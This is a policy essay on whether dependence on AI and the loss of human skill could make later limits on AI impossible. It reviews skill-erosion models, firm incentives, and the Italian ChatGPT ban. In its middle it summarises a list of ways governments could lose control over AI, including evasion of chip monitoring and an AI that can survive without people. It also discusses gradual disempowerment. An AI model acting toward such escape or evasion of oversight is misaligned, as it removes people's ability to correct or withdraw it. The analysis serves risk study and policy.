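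*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available with six spoken where it wasn't. It found no evidence of an effect on edits or on the number of editors, although page views may have grown less where ChatGPT was available. The paper suggests that people kept editing because it is a social activity. If so, some Wikipedia editors are already the kind of people Robbins has in mind, who contribute for reasons that AI doesn't remove. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, since language models make it easier for new editors to start but also lead others to expect more of them.

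Programmers who no longer post on Stack Overflow may be working through their problems in private conversations with AI instead. Kallel and El Louadi point out that counts of public posts can't show whether knowledge has disappeared or moved. The difference matters less to a programmer who can't find the answer in either case. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that AI companies own the records of those conversations and can use them to improve their own models while the public archive goes out of date.

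## Could dependence on AI make later limits impossible?

When programmers stop posting solutions and the public archive goes out of date, losing their AI assistants would cost them more than never having had any. The same could happen in hospitals, banks and power stations. This gives an argument that joins the case for limits to the worry about lost skill:

1. To withdraw or restrict an AI system safely, a society needs people who can do the essential work without it and judge the output of whatever AI remains.
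2. People who rely on AI for long enough lose those skills or never learn them.
3. A society that waits too long may therefore keep the legal power to restrict AI but be unable to bear the consequences of using it.

Suppose a health minister learns that the AI system that reads her country's medical scans has a dangerous flaw. If the hospitals still have enough practised radiologists, she can withdraw it immediately, though patients will wait longer for their results. If they don't, withdrawing it might kill more people than the flaw would, so she leaves it running. The anti-machinists in Butler's novel destroyed their machines before they became that dependent on them.

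### Finding the way back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population that could get stuck relying on AI. Everyone does the same kind of work, either alone or with AI, and each person has a skill level between 0 and 1. Working alone gives a person a benefit equal to their skill, while working with AI gives a benefit of b regardless of skill. A person's skill rises towards 1 while they work alone and falls towards 0 while they use AI.

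People occasionally look at what someone else is doing and may copy it, with a higher chance if that person earns more. They don't foresee how the switch will turn out. A long-time AI user who copies a successful expert earns only what her own diminished skill is worth.

Experts take up AI only when b is above 1, so that AI-assisted work pays more than theirs. If skill never faded, they would drop AI as soon as b fell below 1 again. Because it does fade, b has to fall much further. Imagine one person who gives up AI when everyone else uses it. She starts with no skill, regains it at a rate λ, and goes back to AI at a rate k. Working alone spreads only if she persuades, on average, more than one other person before she gives up, which happens if her average skill during that time is higher than b. When earnings have little influence on whom people copy, the condition is

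b < λ/(λ + k)

If λ is 0.2 a week and k is 0.5 a week, b has to fall below 0.29. In Lambiotte's simulations, where earnings matter more, the threshold is 0.32, or 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast people lose skill, because someone who gives up AI starts with none. But faster loss makes it easier to slide into dependence. When b is 0.6, the tipping point is at 71 per cent of people using AI if skill fades half as fast as people regain it, and at 48 per cent if it fades twice as fast.

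Average skill is a poor guide to whether a population will return to working without AI. For example, two towns could both have a b of 0.6, with 70 per cent of people using AI and 60 per cent fully skilled while the rest have no skill. In the first town, everyone who works alone is skilled, as are 43 per cent of the AI users. In the second, only a third of those who work alone are skilled, but 71 per cent of the AI users are. Lambiotte's simulations imply that the first town will return to working without AI and that everyone in the second will end up using it. People in the first town can see that working alone gives good results. In the second it usually gives poor results, and the skilled AI users are losing their skill in the meantime. A skilled person who works alone contributes about three times as much to a return to unaided work as a skilled AI user does. A national test of unaided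 skill could therefore be falsely reassuring, because both towns would get the same score.

A period of cheap AI can also leave people reliant on AI after it ends. Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2 in simulations. Every simulated population returned to working mostly alone when the increase lasted 15 weeks, but none did when it lasted 17. Populations return more easily if AI-assisted work loses value as everyone's output becomes more alike.

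Lambiotte hasn't fitted the model to data, so the weeks could just as well be years. The model is also about whether people would stop relying on AI by choice, whereas a government that withdrew AI wouldn't have to wait for them to copy each other. Everyone would have to practise, and by the model's equation they would regain half their lost skill in about three and a half weeks and 90 per cent in under twelve. If the weeks are really years, this would take about three and a half years and nearly twelve, which would be very disruptive but not impossible. The equation assumes that people can relearn by themselves, which is optimistic for a generation that never learned the work and has nobody to learn from.

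### Who pays to keep people in practice?

Employers decide how much of most people's work goes to AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company whose AI is better than its workers but sometimes fails, leaving them to do the job alone. Keeping a worker involved lowers output while the AI is working, but maintains the skill she will need when it fails.

Let h be the share of the work that passes through her, and π the chance that the AI fails. Her skill holds steady when

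h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where γ is how fast she loses skill and φ is how fast she learns. If γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, she needs to be involved in 63 per cent of the work when the AI fails 35 per cent of the time, and in 92 per cent when it fails 5 per cent of the time. More reliable AI gives her fewer chances to practise alone, so she needs more involvement to stay in practice. But it also gives the company less reason to pay for that involvement, because it will rarely need her.

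If workers can't leave, the company invests most in the least skilled, because they improve the most for each hour of involvement and their wages rise the least as they improve. It wants them to be only skilled enough to handle an emergency.

Workers who leave take their skill with them, but the chance to build skill may also attract workers to a job. Singh and colleagues assume that all companies pay the same wage for the same skill. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, companies invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit. If workers care a lot, companies can compete for them by keeping them in practice. Companies may then favour the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level, because extra skill is worth most to those workers. Two identical companies can also behave differently. In one example, the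 company that builds skill earns 7.47 per worker, while a rival that relies on hiring people trained there earns 7.73.

None of this produces the reserve that a national limit would need. The least skilled workers might keep a service running for an afternoon, but they would struggle to tell whether an AI system's advice was sound. A company also plans for its own system failing, when it might borrow staff or buy help from elsewhere. If a government withdrew the system everywhere, every company would need that help at once. Regulators could require a minimum amount of unaided work in critical jobs. Singh and colleagues mention existing measures of this kind, such as requiring people to handle a set number of cases without AI before they may use it.

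### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments could also lose the ability to restrain AI through developments unrelated to human skill. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen that could stop governments from imposing a compute cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, if they later decided they needed it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates each development by how hard it would be to reverse.

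| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; developers train a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model is released; an AI system that can survive without people is released |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers can train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society depends on AI or strongly supports it; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
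| Possible | Developers evade the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Only one of the fifteen is directly about dependence, and it isn't among the five that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. A released model, for example, is hard to recall even if nobody depends on it. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone with a few chips can then run it, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Having doctors and engineers who can work well without AI would not make the model easier to recall.

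Barnett's point about dependence is also mainly political. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people can easily see what they would lose if it were limited. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and some people have AI companions. People can object to limits without having lost any skill, just as most drivers could learn to manage without a car but would still vote against a ban on driving. Dependence also makes a dangerous model harder to deal with, because governments would have to monitor or restrict the use of AI systems that people rely on.

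Nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so Barnett advises governments to act early. This is good advice for fairly cheap precautions, such as recording where chips are. It helps less in deciding how much to sacrifice, since that point might be a long way off. His main recommendations concern chips, their supply, monitoring, information about AI's abilities and diplomacy. A government could follow all of them and still have too few radiologists to withdraw a faulty AI system.

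### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by improving gradually, without any hostile system or single breakthrough. They think existing trends and incentives would be enough to erode people's influence over the main systems that run society.

One reason to take this seriously is that those systems now depend on people. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and workers can strike if it ignores them. If AI did most of the work, the government would have less reason to look after people, and they would have less to bargain with. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version in which AI takes over so many jobs that people can't afford basic necessities.

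Keeping people skilled would not be enough to prevent this, because an excellent accountant has little bargaining power if AI can do the accounts for a hundredth of the price. Limiting new models might not be enough either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which a cap would interrupt. Even under a cap, though, companies could give existing systems more of the work.

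However, people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies try hard not to offend them because they vote. People might keep a good deal of influence in the same way, as long as elections still decided who governed.

### What people manage without AI

Italy provided a test in spring 2023, when a ban made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. A separate analysis found no general loss of output among experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers did more and better work during the ban.

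This recovery is encouraging, but ChatGPT was only about four months old, so nearly all of the programmers had learned to program without it. Some of the recovery may also have come from people getting around the ban, since use of tools for evading censorship rose.

Later evidence is less informative about what people can do. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes both practical reliance and emotional attachment. People who post about an outage are probably more upset by it than most, and their posts don't show how much work they got done. In a preliminary experiment, people who expected to have AI and then lost it wrote less and took longer than people who had never expected it. Afterwards they were more likely to accept wrong answers from AI. We seem to lack good measurements of how workers coped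 with outages in 2025 and 2026, when many more of them relied on AI.

Even good measurements would not show how people would cope with a lasting limit. During a one-day outage, people can postpone hard work. They couldn't do that under a limit lasting several years, but they could retrain, hire and reorganise. They could also learn from textbooks, recordings and old code, though recovering a lost skill could still take years, as it did with Fogbank.

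A limit on AI also rarely requires people to stop using it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep their existing models, and Barnett favours this because people would give up less under the limit. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, they went on selling AI. A hospital that depends on its scan-reading system could therefore accept a freeze on new models quite easily. It would still need people who could tell when the old system was becoming less reliable because of new diseases or new scanners.

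That answer fails if the existing system is the danger, as in the minister's case. She might still return to an earlier version, if someone had kept one working and it didn't have the same flaw. Keeping older, better-understood systems ready could be cheaper than keeping enough people in practice to replace AI completely, and the two precautions would work well together.

### Is deskilling a safety risk?

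Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI safety research has overlooked deskilling and addiction to AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health, and none with deskilling. Technical documents from the main AI companies also covered these threats much less than subjects such as hate speech, cyberattacks and factual errors.

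A keyword search can miss papers that use different words, and much of the work on AI and skill appears in medical, educational and economic journals. The count therefore shows only that AI conferences neglect the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard think the neglect is partly because companies have little to gain financially from an assistant that makes its users think harder or tells them to stop using it.

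They propose both kinds of assistant anyway. In one demonstration, they told the model DeepSeek V3.2 to protect the user's ability to think, and it answered a request for a recipe with questions instead of a long reply. They would also consider time limits that shut the assistant off. They accept that researchers still have to test these measures. In Lambiotte's model, tools that keep people mentally involved slow the loss of skill, so it takes a longer period of cheap AI to trap a population. Retraining makes it easier for a population that already depends on AI to return, but these tools don't.

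Whether deskilling is a safety risk depends on the skill. Evidence of lasting harm is still thin, as the colonoscopy studies show, but some skills are themselves safeguards. Singh and colleagues report that AI now writes about three quarters of Google's new code, which engineers then approve. If the engineers could no longer recognise bad code, their approval would offer little protection. A company that counts human review among its safeguards should occasionally plant errors in the work and check whether its reviewers find them without AI.
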